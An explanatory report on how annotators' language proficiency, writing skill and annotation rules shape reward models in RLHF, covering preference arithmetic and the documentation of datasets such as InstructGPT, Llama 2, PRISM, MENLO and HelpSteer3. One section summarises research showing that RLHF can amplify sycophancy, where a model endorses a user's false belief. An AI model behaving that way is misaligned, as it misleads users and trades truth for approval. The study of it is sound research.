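# How annotators' writing skill and language proficiency affect what reward models learn

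## How annotators' choices and words become a reward signal

Developers build a conversational language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers train it to answer questions and follow instructions, and they rely on people for part of this work. An *annotator* is a person who compares, rates, writes or comments on text that developers use to train a model, and an *annotator pool* is the group recruited for one dataset or part of one. Some annotators volunteer, but professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models, according to Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training.

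Annotator pools can be large and linguistically mixed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, who were instructed to explain their judgements in English. English is presumably a second language for many of them. Whether that matters to the finished model depends on how an annotator's judgement or sentence becomes something a model can learn from.

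The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators judge responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They acknowledged that the model reflected "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

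### One comparison

In an invented example, an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Why does ice float?" The first reads "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." The second reads "Ice floats because it is colder than the water around it." The annotator picks the first, and the record of that choice is a *preference label*. If the annotator also writes a line such as "the second response confuses temperature with density", that line is a *written comment*.

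Real annotation tasks add more steps to this basic process. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could also mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the three scores for each remaining pair. They published the pairs whose average rounded to zero but didn't use them to train reward models.

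This kind of label is relative. Lambert points out that the winning response may be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

### Four routes into training

Annotators sometimes write the *prompts*. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to invent tasks, because early users of the underlying model seldom submitted instructions. The wording of a prompt affects the model only indirectly. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that trainers usually exclude prompts from the text a model learns to reproduce, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. But prompts determine the range of topics and phrasings the model practises on. If annotators write short, simple requests, the model practises on those.

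*Demonstrations* have a much more direct effect. A demonstration is a model answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate, and training raises the probability of each of its words. Training therefore reinforces an idiom, a stock opening or a grammatical slip as much as it reinforces the facts. InstructGPT's demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, machine-written answers now dominate this stage, but developers still need human ones for unfamiliar tasks such as professional work in healthcare and law.

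*Choices between responses* contain none of the annotator's words. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Such a ranking can reflect how well the annotator understood the responses and what kind of prose the annotator likes, but it cannot pass on the annotator's own clumsy writing.

*Written comments* put the annotator's own language back into the training data. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion dataset to the preference labels, annotators wrote feedback on responses, and separate pools edited the responses to follow it. NVIDIA then trained one model to write feedback, using the annotators' comments as text to imitate, and another to make edits. Comments can also help train a *generative reward model*, which writes a critique of the responses before naming the better one, though its trainers then need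 some way to score the critique as well as the verdict. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, written critiques are a richer signal than a bare choice but harder to collect, and developers do not often use them extensively.

It is hard to establish how much human language still enters the newest models by each route. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models as unknown, and says that, apart from preference labels, human data is now used mainly for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. However, Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate, despite having the strongest models.

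### Proficiency, fluency, writing skill and verbosity

The phrase "good English" can blur the differences between a person's proficiency, a text's fluency and its factual correctness. *Proficiency* is how well a person understands and produces a language, as measured by a test or reported by the person. *Fluency* is how natural and free of language errors a text is. A person of modest proficiency can submit fluent text with the help of software, and a native speaker in a hurry can submit text full of slips. The sentence "Ice float because water is expanding when it freeze" is correct despite its grammatical errors, while "Ice floats because it is colder" is fluent but wrong.

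*Writing skill* is the ability to choose and order what one says so that a reader can use it. It differs from language proficiency, since many people lack it in their first language and many have it in their second. *Verbosity* means using more words than the content needs, so a long answer to a hard question isn't necessarily verbose. *Length bias* is a tendency to score longer responses higher (or lower) than shorter ones of equal quality.

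The four routes draw on these abilities differently. Writing a demonstration requires all of them, while choosing between two responses mostly requires reading. People can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, because judging is generally easier than producing. So halting writing from a pool of annotators is rather weak evidence about the labels they give. For example, an annotator who writes in short, plain sentences may admire ornate prose or distrust it.

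*Model values* here means what a trained model consistently favours in its judgements and its answers, including moral stances and standards of good writing. Judgements and answers need separate measurement because a model can favour different things in each. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

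### From labels to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a response instead of a prediction of the next word. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. Nobody tells the model what the number should be. It sees only pairs, and the link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

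P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Inverting the formula converts a preference rate p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of annotators prefer the density answer about ice, the odds are four to one and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the pairs. Because this loss depends only on differences between scores, adding 10 to every score would not change it.

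Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It combines accuracy, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotators' psychology and culture, into one number. Common practice also reduces graded labels to a win or loss, which discards the strength of the preference. A "slightly better" given for a pleasant turn of phrase then counts as much as a "much better" given for a correct fact.

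The labels also don't establish which property of an answer led the annotator to prefer it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and that an irrelevant feature can look just like a relevant one. If formal answers in the data are also more careful, a reward model may reward formality, care, or some mixture of the two.

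### Random error and a shared tilt

Annotators' judgements go wrong in two ways, which have very different consequences. The next few paragraphs use invented figures to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that careful readers would prefer the density answer 80% of the time, and that inattention or a misread word flips 10% of the labels at random. The observed rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the density answer still scores higher. Collecting more labels with the same error rate would not recover the 80%, but it would make it more certain which answer careful readers prefer, as long as the flip rate is below one half.

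A third response might read, "Ice floats owing to its lower density, a consequence of the expansion that water undergoes upon freezing." It has the same content as the plain density answer but is worded more formally. If the pool picks the formal version 52% of the time, a reward model that fits this rate gives formality a reward of ln(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.08. More labels make matters worse, in a sense, because the model learns the 0.08 more exactly. In a hundred such comparisons by one annotator, 52 formal choices would look like chance. Distinguishing a 52% share from chance by the usual statistical standard takes roughly 2,500 independent comparisons. That is far more than a check on any one annotator would involve, but a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference is easily large enough, with some 40,000 pairs.

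A preference for formal answers can shift the pool's labels even if only some annotators share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the pool's rate as p + f × d, where p is the rate without the shift and f is the fraction of labels from annotators whose preference is shifted by d. If 40% of labels come from people who pick the formal answer 55% of the time and the rest are neutral, the pool picks it 52% of the time. The paper is about annotators under stress and offers a hypothesis without data, but the formula would apply equally to a shift caused by schooling or by learning English through textbooks.

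They also calculate the effect of clustering, where annotators who share a vendor, a region and a set of instructions may make correlated judgements. This correlation doesn't change the average tilt, but it makes the tilt harder to measure. In their illustration, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, give about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

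The usual remedy for noisy labels is to ask several people and combine their answers. This works well against random error, and a majority vote of three independent annotators turns the 74% into 83%. But filtering for agreement cannot remove a preference that the annotators share. The same majority vote turns the 52% into 53% and raises the reward for formality from 0.08 to 0.12.

Limited proficiency could contribute to both problems at once. An annotator who can't follow an explanation of density will make errors about content but can still easily see which answer looks more formal. Content errors at the rate above would cut the quality gap to 1.05 and leave the formality reward at 0.08. The formality reward would then rise from about 6% to about 8% of the gap, even though annotators' preference for formality hadn't changed.

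Agreement statistics are not enough to tell which kind of departure is occurring. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements could be slips or differences of taste. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the annotators, but it could have been a shared sense of what makes a good answer or a shared taste in prose.

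*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a tendency that annotators share, which is to rate more typical text as more helpful. The researchers used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each text was by the probability that a pretrained model assigned to it. The weight on typicality was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both far beyond what chance would give. However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and some of the weight could reflect typical text being clearer. The analysis also does not show whether second-language readers favour familiar wording more than native speakers do.

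A preference that annotators share may not be a mistake. If the eventual users like formal answers as much as the annotators do, a reward for formality is accurate. *compar:IA* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on the French government's public platform for comparing chatbots, where an answer's style can bias votes and, with open-ended prompts, this bias is hard to separate from what users really prefer. A shared preference becomes a distortion when the annotators' taste differs from that of the people the model will serve, or when training amplifies it beyond anything the annotators expressed.

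### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

The last step of RLHF adjusts the language model, called the *policy*, to earn a high reward r. Trainers normally add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Under the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r / β). A small β makes the penalty weak, so reward affects the policy more strongly.

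In the ice example, suppose the starting model gives the formal and plain versions equally often, and the formal version, which annotators preferred by 52 to 48, has a reward advantage of 0.08. The odds of a formal answer rise by a factor of exp(0.08 / β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 2.2, and the share of formal answers rises from 50% to 69%. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 5, and the share reaches 83%.

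| Formal answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 36% | 55% |
| 50% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 80% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the reward model has learned the tilt exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Actual reward models fit many pairs at once and leave some error, and actual training stops short of the optimum. The two answers also differ only in formality. If the formal answer were wrong and the plain one right, a reward of 0.08 for formality would matter little against a quality gap of 1.39.

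In the middle row, where β = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' own 52%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this match requires both β = 1 and a starting policy that is equally likely to give each answer, which no real language model is. They also consider training with no penalty. A reward model that accurately records a 51 to 49 split then yields a policy that always gives the majority's answer, even if no annotator made a mistake.

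The effect of the tilt depends on its size relative to β, not on β alone. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so a β of 0.1 may be a gentle setting for one reward model and a harsh one for another.

Zhang and colleagues derive a version of the same result for typical wording. If the reward includes the log-probability of the text with weight α, then among equally good answers the optimal policy raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, and a 60 to 40 split between two such answers becomes 69 to 31, so the more common wording becomes even more common although it is no better.

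Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under the ideal policy above, any trait of responses becomes more frequent exactly when it correlates, across the starting model's responses, with the exponentially weighted reward. The size of the change also depends on how much the starting model varies. If it almost never produces formal answers, or almost always does, training has little variation to act on. Their proof also shows that a trait with a lower average reward can still spread under strong optimisation, because a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

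They tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the last link, that selecting answers with a reward that favours agreement makes behaviour more sycophantic. However, the experiment started with finished reward models and did not vary who the annotators were or how well they read and wrote.

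## What dataset documents say about annotators' language skills

The arithmetic above applies to any preference that annotators share. To connect a preference with proficiency, researchers need to know how well the annotators read and wrote the language they worked in, and they mostly depend on developers to publish this information alongside their models and datasets. Some developers tested their annotators. Others asked annotators to describe their own level, or assumed they were fluent because they lived in a certain country or chose to work in a certain language. Researchers can compare each person's test score or self-description with their labels only if the developer released both under the same identifier.

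### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data annotation company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with those of its own researchers and looked for about 75% agreement on each. It scored the written answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6. Staff treated these cutoffs as flexible and used their judgement to make the final selection.

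OpenAI did not test English separately when it selected InstructGPT's annotators. Candidates' written answers must have exposed some weak prose, but the prompts called for nuance, and a mark out of 7 doesn't show whether a candidate lost points for tact or for grammar. The annotators were probably competent writers of English, but how competent is unknown.

OpenAI also sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The percentages fit 18 answers, so the two largest groups had four people each. Almost 90% had a university degree. The published results cover gender, ethnicity and age, but not first language.

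Nationality is a poor substitute for a measure of English proficiency. English is an official language in the Philippines, India and Zimbabwe, and a Filipino graduate may have done most of their schooling in it, while an American may have grown up speaking Spanish. OpenAI describes the annotators as "primarily English-speaking", which could mean that English was their first language or only that they worked in it. About half of the annotators didn't answer the survey, and OpenAI did not publish how many labels each person contributed. If two or three people produced most of the labels, readers can learn little from the survey averages about whose English shaped the model.

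The demonstrations left limited room for personal style because most were short. Contractors wrote the prompts for about 11,300 of the 12,700 training examples, and the median demonstration for those prompts was 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around a dozen words. Demonstrations for real users' prompts were longer, with a median of 39 tokens.

OpenAI's instructions to annotators for evaluating finished models list clear language as a mark of helpfulness and overly long or rambling answers as a fault. But OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, and it is unclear how much of this guidance applied when annotators produced the training labels.

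### Anthropic's spot-checks of writing

Anthropic selected annotators based on their writing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They therefore read samples of the annotators' writing instead of filtering people by the quality of their labels, which would have been harder.

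The researchers began with workers in the United States on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a list of "select" workers. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way. The select group eventually had around 30 people, about half from each platform.

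In a typical week, MTurk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the select group's comparisons and Upwork freelancers supplied 15 to 20%. The two groups were similar in size, so the average MTurk worker supplied four to six times as many comparisons as the average freelancer. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, which rewarded quick conversations, while freelancers could be paid by the hour. If the two groups' preferences differed, pay and pace could explain the difference as easily as language.

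The spot-checks covered the messages that annotators sent to the model. They did not test grammar or reading, and a person can write lively, inventive prompts in imperfect English. Anthropic seems to have relied on US residence as a sign of proficiency. It had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and found their data "considerably lower" in quality, but this finding also came from spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Because the spot-checks looked at writing, the finding may reflect weaker prose rather than weaker judgement.

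Bai and colleagues offer weak evidence against the conjecture that better writers are better judges. They had annotators review one another's conversations and considered using each person's performance as a reviewer, which is a form of judging, to estimate their quality as a conversation author. The reviewing scores agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of the conversation authors. However, the reviewing scores were unreliable. Annotators who raised harder topics often got lower agreement scores because those topics made it harder to choose between answers.

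Bai and colleagues also labeled about 320 examples themselves and agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of them. The researchers had deliberately let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, so some disagreement was to be expected.

In the last phase of data collection, the interface let Upwork freelancers edit one of the model's responses, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as preferred over the original. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons in that phase, or at most about 2,200, involved such edits. In those cases, the reward model learned to favour wording that an annotator had partly written.

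Like OpenAI, Anthropic surveyed its annotators' demographics anonymously, so nobody can match the answers to the comparisons.

### Llama 2's four tests

Meta went further and tested language skill directly. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on a model whose weights Meta released that year, describes four tests for prospective annotators for the model's chat version.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
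|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team's preferences on more than 26 |
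| 4 | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

The first test covers the relevant abilities unusually well. It would not necessarily have favoured native speakers, because scoring 90% in grammar requires a good command of standard written English, which some native speakers never acquire and many second-language speakers learn at school. But Meta published neither the scores nor the annotators' first languages, so the outcome is unknown.

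The second and third tests selected for more than language skill. For the third, members of Meta's team answered the questions first, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on at least 27 of the 31. Suppose two candidates read and write English equally well, but one agrees with the team on 90% of such questions and the other on 75%. If the questions are independent, the first candidate has about an 81% chance of passing and the second about 8%.

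Some of the disagreement this screening removed would have come from careless reading, which Meta had good reason to exclude. The rest would have been differences of opinion about what makes a good answer. For example, a candidate with perfect English could have failed because they found the team's preferred answers too wordy. The annotators who passed were both more proficient than the applicants as a whole and closer to Meta's taste, and their labels can't show which of the two led to a given preference. InstructGPT's screening has a milder form of the same problem, since it also rewarded agreement with researchers.

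Touvron and colleagues at Meta then had a team of content managers review the written annotations and approve only those free of grammar, spelling and other writing errors. Reviewers could correct small mistakes or improve the structure, cohesiveness and style before approving an answer. If it needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback. Some of the demonstrations used to train Llama 2 had therefore been edited by a reviewer, so their fluency is weak evidence of the annotator's own proficiency.

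Even so, the team found that good annotators wrote very differently from one another, and that a model trained on their demonstrations also learned from the worst examples. They came to see people as more useful for comparing answers than for writing them. They also found that models performed markedly differently depending on which vendor supplied the data. Differences in language skill could explain this, as could differences in instructions, pay or checking, but the team did not investigate the cause.

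### Datasets in many languages

Annotators' proficiency is easy to overlook in an English dataset, but a multilingual dataset requires people who can read or write languages such as Thai and Swahili, and its developers have to decide who qualifies. Several developers have let contributors judge their own proficiency.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest volunteer effort. More than 13,500 volunteers produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. They wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, and rated and ranked one another's messages. Volunteers did not have to pass a language test, though others could flag a message as low quality or in the wrong language. The released files give each contributor an anonymous identifier, so researchers can collect everything one person wrote. The files do not include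 anyone's first language or proficiency, so researchers could only roughly estimate proficiency from the writing.

The *Aya Dataset* (2024), by Singh, Vargus and colleagues, contains about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, from contributors whom the project describes as fluent speakers. The contributors themselves reported which languages they knew when they signed up. The project released their stated languages and dialects under anonymous identifiers, so readers can see that one person claimed three languages and contributed in two of them, but not how well that person knew each. In some languages a handful of people wrote most of the examples, so a model trained on such data may learn those people's habits as though they were features of the language.

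PRISM is the most useful of these datasets for studying proficiency. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold conversations with 21 language models and score the responses. Participants also reported their English proficiency in a survey, and the released data links each person's survey answers to their conversations and scores. Researchers can therefore compare the preferences of self-described native speakers with those of people who report lower proficiency, and examine their writing.

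That comparison relies on rough self-reports, since a modest person and a confident one may describe the same level of English differently. Almost all the conversations were in English, so the participants probably included few people with very weak English. People also chose their own topics, so the groups mostly scored different responses to different prompts, and a gap between the groups might come from what they asked about.

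Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The conversations are in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Country and working language provide some information about an annotator's background. A person in Italy who annotates in Italian is very likely a native speaker, while a person in India who annotates in English or Hindi might have learned that language second or third.

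*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), another Meta project, sets a much stricter standard for annotators. The researchers collected ratings of model responses in 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English and both European and Latin American Spanish. They used third-party companies to recruit native speakers from the region where each variety is spoken. They gave candidates screening tests and tried them out on practice items before assigning real work. They also trained one or two experts per language, who gave the other annotators feedback and rated some of the responses. When training and testing automated judges, the researchers treated an expert's rating as the correct one wherever they had one.

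According to the paper, the screening tests were meant to remove unreliable annotators and measured how well each person applied the rating guidelines. Native speakers were assumed to be proficient. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether a sentence sounds natural, but weaker for judging whether a text is well written.

Even the number of annotators is unclear. The paper's total of 1,934 is the sum of separate counts for the four qualities they rated, so someone who rated both fluency and tone was probably counted twice. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2026) give the figure as more than 450 on a conference poster, also titled *MENLO*.

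MENLO's annotators agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For fluency, alpha was 0.85 in Greek and 0.73 in Australian English. A pilot reported by Whitehouse and colleagues suggests that native intuition does not explain the high average. The researchers first worked in five languages that they spoke themselves and struggled to agree on which responses had a suitable local tone. In the pilot as a whole, 75% of paired ratings fell within one point of each other on the five-point scale. After the researchers revised the prompts, guidelines and annotation process, the figure across all 47 language varieties was 80%. In Italian, one of the pilot languages, agreement on local tone fell from 79% to 71%.

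The guidelines also define good style. Under MENLO's fluency rubric, a response with no major errors but "plain or basic" sentence structure earns a 3. A 5 requires sophisticated grammar, a great variety of sentence types, and effective use of bullet points, but also no verbosity. Annotators who follow this rubric will give plain writing a lower score, whatever their own taste or first language. If a reward model trained on such ratings scores elaborate sentences higher, the cause may be the rubric rather than the annotators' proficiency.

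MENLO is also one of the few datasets whose creators tested how training on the ratings changed a model's behaviour. They trained a small language model to predict the ratings, then used it as a generative reward model to train another copy of the same small model. They left out local factual accuracy, which their judges were poor at rating. Native speakers of ten language varieties preferred the responses from after this training 56% of the time and those from before it 35% of the time, and the average score rose by 0.36 points. Scores from an automated judge that the team had also trained on MENLO rose by 0.86 on the same ten varieties.

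Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automated judges favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". If so, even a reward model that learned from native speakers can push a model towards an exaggerated version of the writing they like. Every annotator in the project was a native speaker, so the experiment can't show whether second-language annotators would have produced a different reward model or led to a different kind of exaggeration.

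### What developers disclose now

Recent reports on major models tend to describe their annotators in less detail than Meta did in 2023. Anthropic says in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it works with data platforms whose workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card addresses fair pay and treatment but doesn't list the workers' countries or languages, or mention any tests. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from the same month, mentions a reward model trained on human preference data but doesn't describe the people who supplied the data.

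Developers have also used models for part of the judging. In the Qwen3 project, an existing Qwen model scored some answers against a reference answer. For Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, the model compared its own responses to open-ended prompts using written criteria, some of which came from the company's data team. A person who writes such a criterion may influence far more judgements than someone who labels a single pair, and the criterion's wording matters, unlike that of a label.

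These examples show that AI feedback has replaced some human labels, but not what proportion. Lambert and HelpSteer3-Preference both indicate that human annotation continues alongside AI feedback. Earlier annotators may also still influence AI feedback, because a model that acts as a judge has usually been through post-training itself and may carry over preferences from the people who labelled its training data.

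Documentation is also thin because developers often buy annotation through layers of companies. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the British campaign group Privacy International, cites 2023 reporting that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know the platform belonged to Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI and Meta. Some did not know what their annotations were for. Vendors also move work between countries as costs change, and the explainer describes tasks becoming scarce in Kenya while work went to Nepal and the Philippines. The mix of first languages among annotators could therefore change during a project, and the developer's report might still describe them as one pool.

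But the vendors clearly have at least some of the missing information. Privacy International reports rates of $23 an hour for expert Finnish speakers and $5.64 for expert Bulgarian writers. A company that sets pay by language must record which language each person works in, and it probably has some way of deciding who counts as an expert.

### What researchers can and cannot study

| Dataset | Evidence of language skill | Released for each annotator |
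|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Written answers to sensitive prompts; no separate language test | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Spot-checks of messages; US residence for MTurk workers | Nothing |
| Llama 2 | Tests of grammar, reading and writing | Nothing |
| OpenAssistant | Assumed from the choice of language | Anonymous identifier |
| Aya | Self-reported fluency | Stated languages and dialects |
| PRISM | Self-reported English proficiency | Proficiency level, linked to scores |
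| Community Alignment | Mostly assumed from country and language | Country and language, but no test score |
| MENLO | Native speakers from the region; screening tests for reliability | No proficiency score |

None of the eight datasets pairs an annotator's labels with a measured proficiency level. Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators the strongest English tests but did not release the results. PRISM has the most open data, including a proficiency level for every participant, but those levels are self-reported.

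Without that combination, researchers can't run the most direct check, which is to see where stronger and weaker readers disagree on the same pairs. They also can't retrain a reward model with the less proficient annotators removed or given less weight to see what changes. They can compare countries or platforms instead, but these differ in pay, instructions and schooling as well as in language.

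Annotator identifiers matter as much as proficiency scores. If a dataset contains written comments and preference labels but doesn't show which came from the same person, nobody can test whether annotators who write at length also choose longer answers. Testing Anthropic's conjecture that good writers make good judges also requires linking each annotator's writing to their labels. The public version of Anthropic's 2022 data contains only the chosen and rejected conversations, so outsiders can't use it to test the conjecture.

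Even with better records, detecting a small effect of proficiency would take many comparisons. Suppose that highly proficient annotators choose the more formal of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and less proficient ones 52%. Telling these rates apart by the usual statistical standard takes about 4,800 independent comparisons from each group. With 30 annotators in total, as in Anthropic's select group, each would have to make about 320, and the result could still depend on the tastes of a few individuals.

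## How written comments and prompts differ between annotators

Developers rarely publish how well their annotators write English, but NVIDIA has published a large amount of its annotators' writing. *HelpSteer3* and its companion set of preference labels contain written comments from four pools of annotators, who worked under nearly the same rules, and NVIDIA reports averages for each pool. These averages show how the text differs between pools, which is the first step in how annotators influence a model. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the annotators' command of English.

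### Four pools and two vendors

More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries and regions wrote feedback for HelpSteer3. Scale AI recruited the General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and Code pools, and the translation company Translated recruited the Multilingual pool. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, Code annotators needed software engineering experience, and Multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language of the responses they judged. The Multilingual pool covered 13 languages, and Chinese made up about 30% of the response pairs.

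Annotators' locations differed widely between pools. In the General and STEM pools, about 90% of annotators were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. In the Code pool, 36% were in those six countries, 20% were in India and 15% were in Egypt. In the Multilingual pool, roughly one in seven was in the six countries, and the most common location was mainland China, with 13%.

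The Multilingual pool probably had the largest share of people writing in a second language, followed by the Code pool. This is a guess from country of residence, which, like nationality, is only a rough guide to first language.

### The rules for comments

Annotators wrote two kinds of comment. Feedback on a single response was 50 to 250 words long and had to begin with a set phrase, such as "The response is mostly helpful". Justifications for choosing one response over another were 10 to 50 words long and began with a phrase like "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". All comments were in English, even those about responses in Korean or Polish.

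The guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce required annotators to write complete sentences without grammar or spelling errors, and to avoid lists, vague remarks and first-person phrases such as "I think that". They could search the web to check facts, but they could not use a language model or copy AI-generated text, and both vendors took measures to prevent this.

The rules make the comments less useful as evidence of proficiency. Grammar mistakes would be the most obvious sign of a second-language writer, but the rules forbid them, and an annotator who is unsure of their English can comply by writing short, safe sentences. The set openings also make annotators sound alike. In justifications, the opening is about 45 characters long, nearly a third of the average Multilingual justification. The main things left to compare are how much annotators wrote and what they wrote about.

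The guidelines also explained how to weigh style when choosing between responses. Overall helpfulness came first, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators were to ignore small typos unless the responses otherwise looked equal. Length and complexity were normally not supposed to affect the choice directly. However, the scale had no zero, so annotators who considered two responses tied had to slightly prefer the shorter one.

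This tie rule is a preference for brevity that came from NVIDIA rather than the annotators. If 10% of pairs are ties and everyone follows the rule, the shorter response wins all of those pairs instead of half, which raises its overall win rate by five percentage points. In every pool, however, the preferred responses were longer on average than the rejected ones. Either annotators seldom considered a pair tied, or they found enough extra value in longer responses to outweigh the rule's effect.

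### What each pool wrote

The table combines figures from *HelpSteer3* and from Wang and colleagues. The correctness and verbosity percentages are the shares of justifications that contain at least one listed word, such as "accurate" or "wrong" for correctness and "concise" or "detailed" for verbosity.

| Pool | Feedback (characters) | Justification (characters) | Mentions correctness | Mentions verbosity | Extra length of preferred responses |
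|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 438 | 228 | 49.4% | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| STEM | 446 | 223 | 62.4% | 33.5% | 10.6% |
| Code | 519 | 247 | 55.1% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 339 | 144 | 41.9% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| All pools | 438 | 215 | 49.4% | 31.2% | – |

Multilingual annotators wrote the shortest feedback and the shortest justifications. Their feedback averaged around 57 words (estimated at about six characters per English word, including the space), just above the 50-word minimum. That minimum probably made the difference between pools smaller. Multilingual feedback was 23% shorter than General feedback, while Multilingual justifications, which had a minimum of only 10 words, were 37% shorter than General ones.

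Comment length varied widely within each pool. The standard deviation in the General pool was 148 characters, larger than the 99-character gap between the General and Multilingual averages, so nobody could reliably tell which pool a comment came from by its length.

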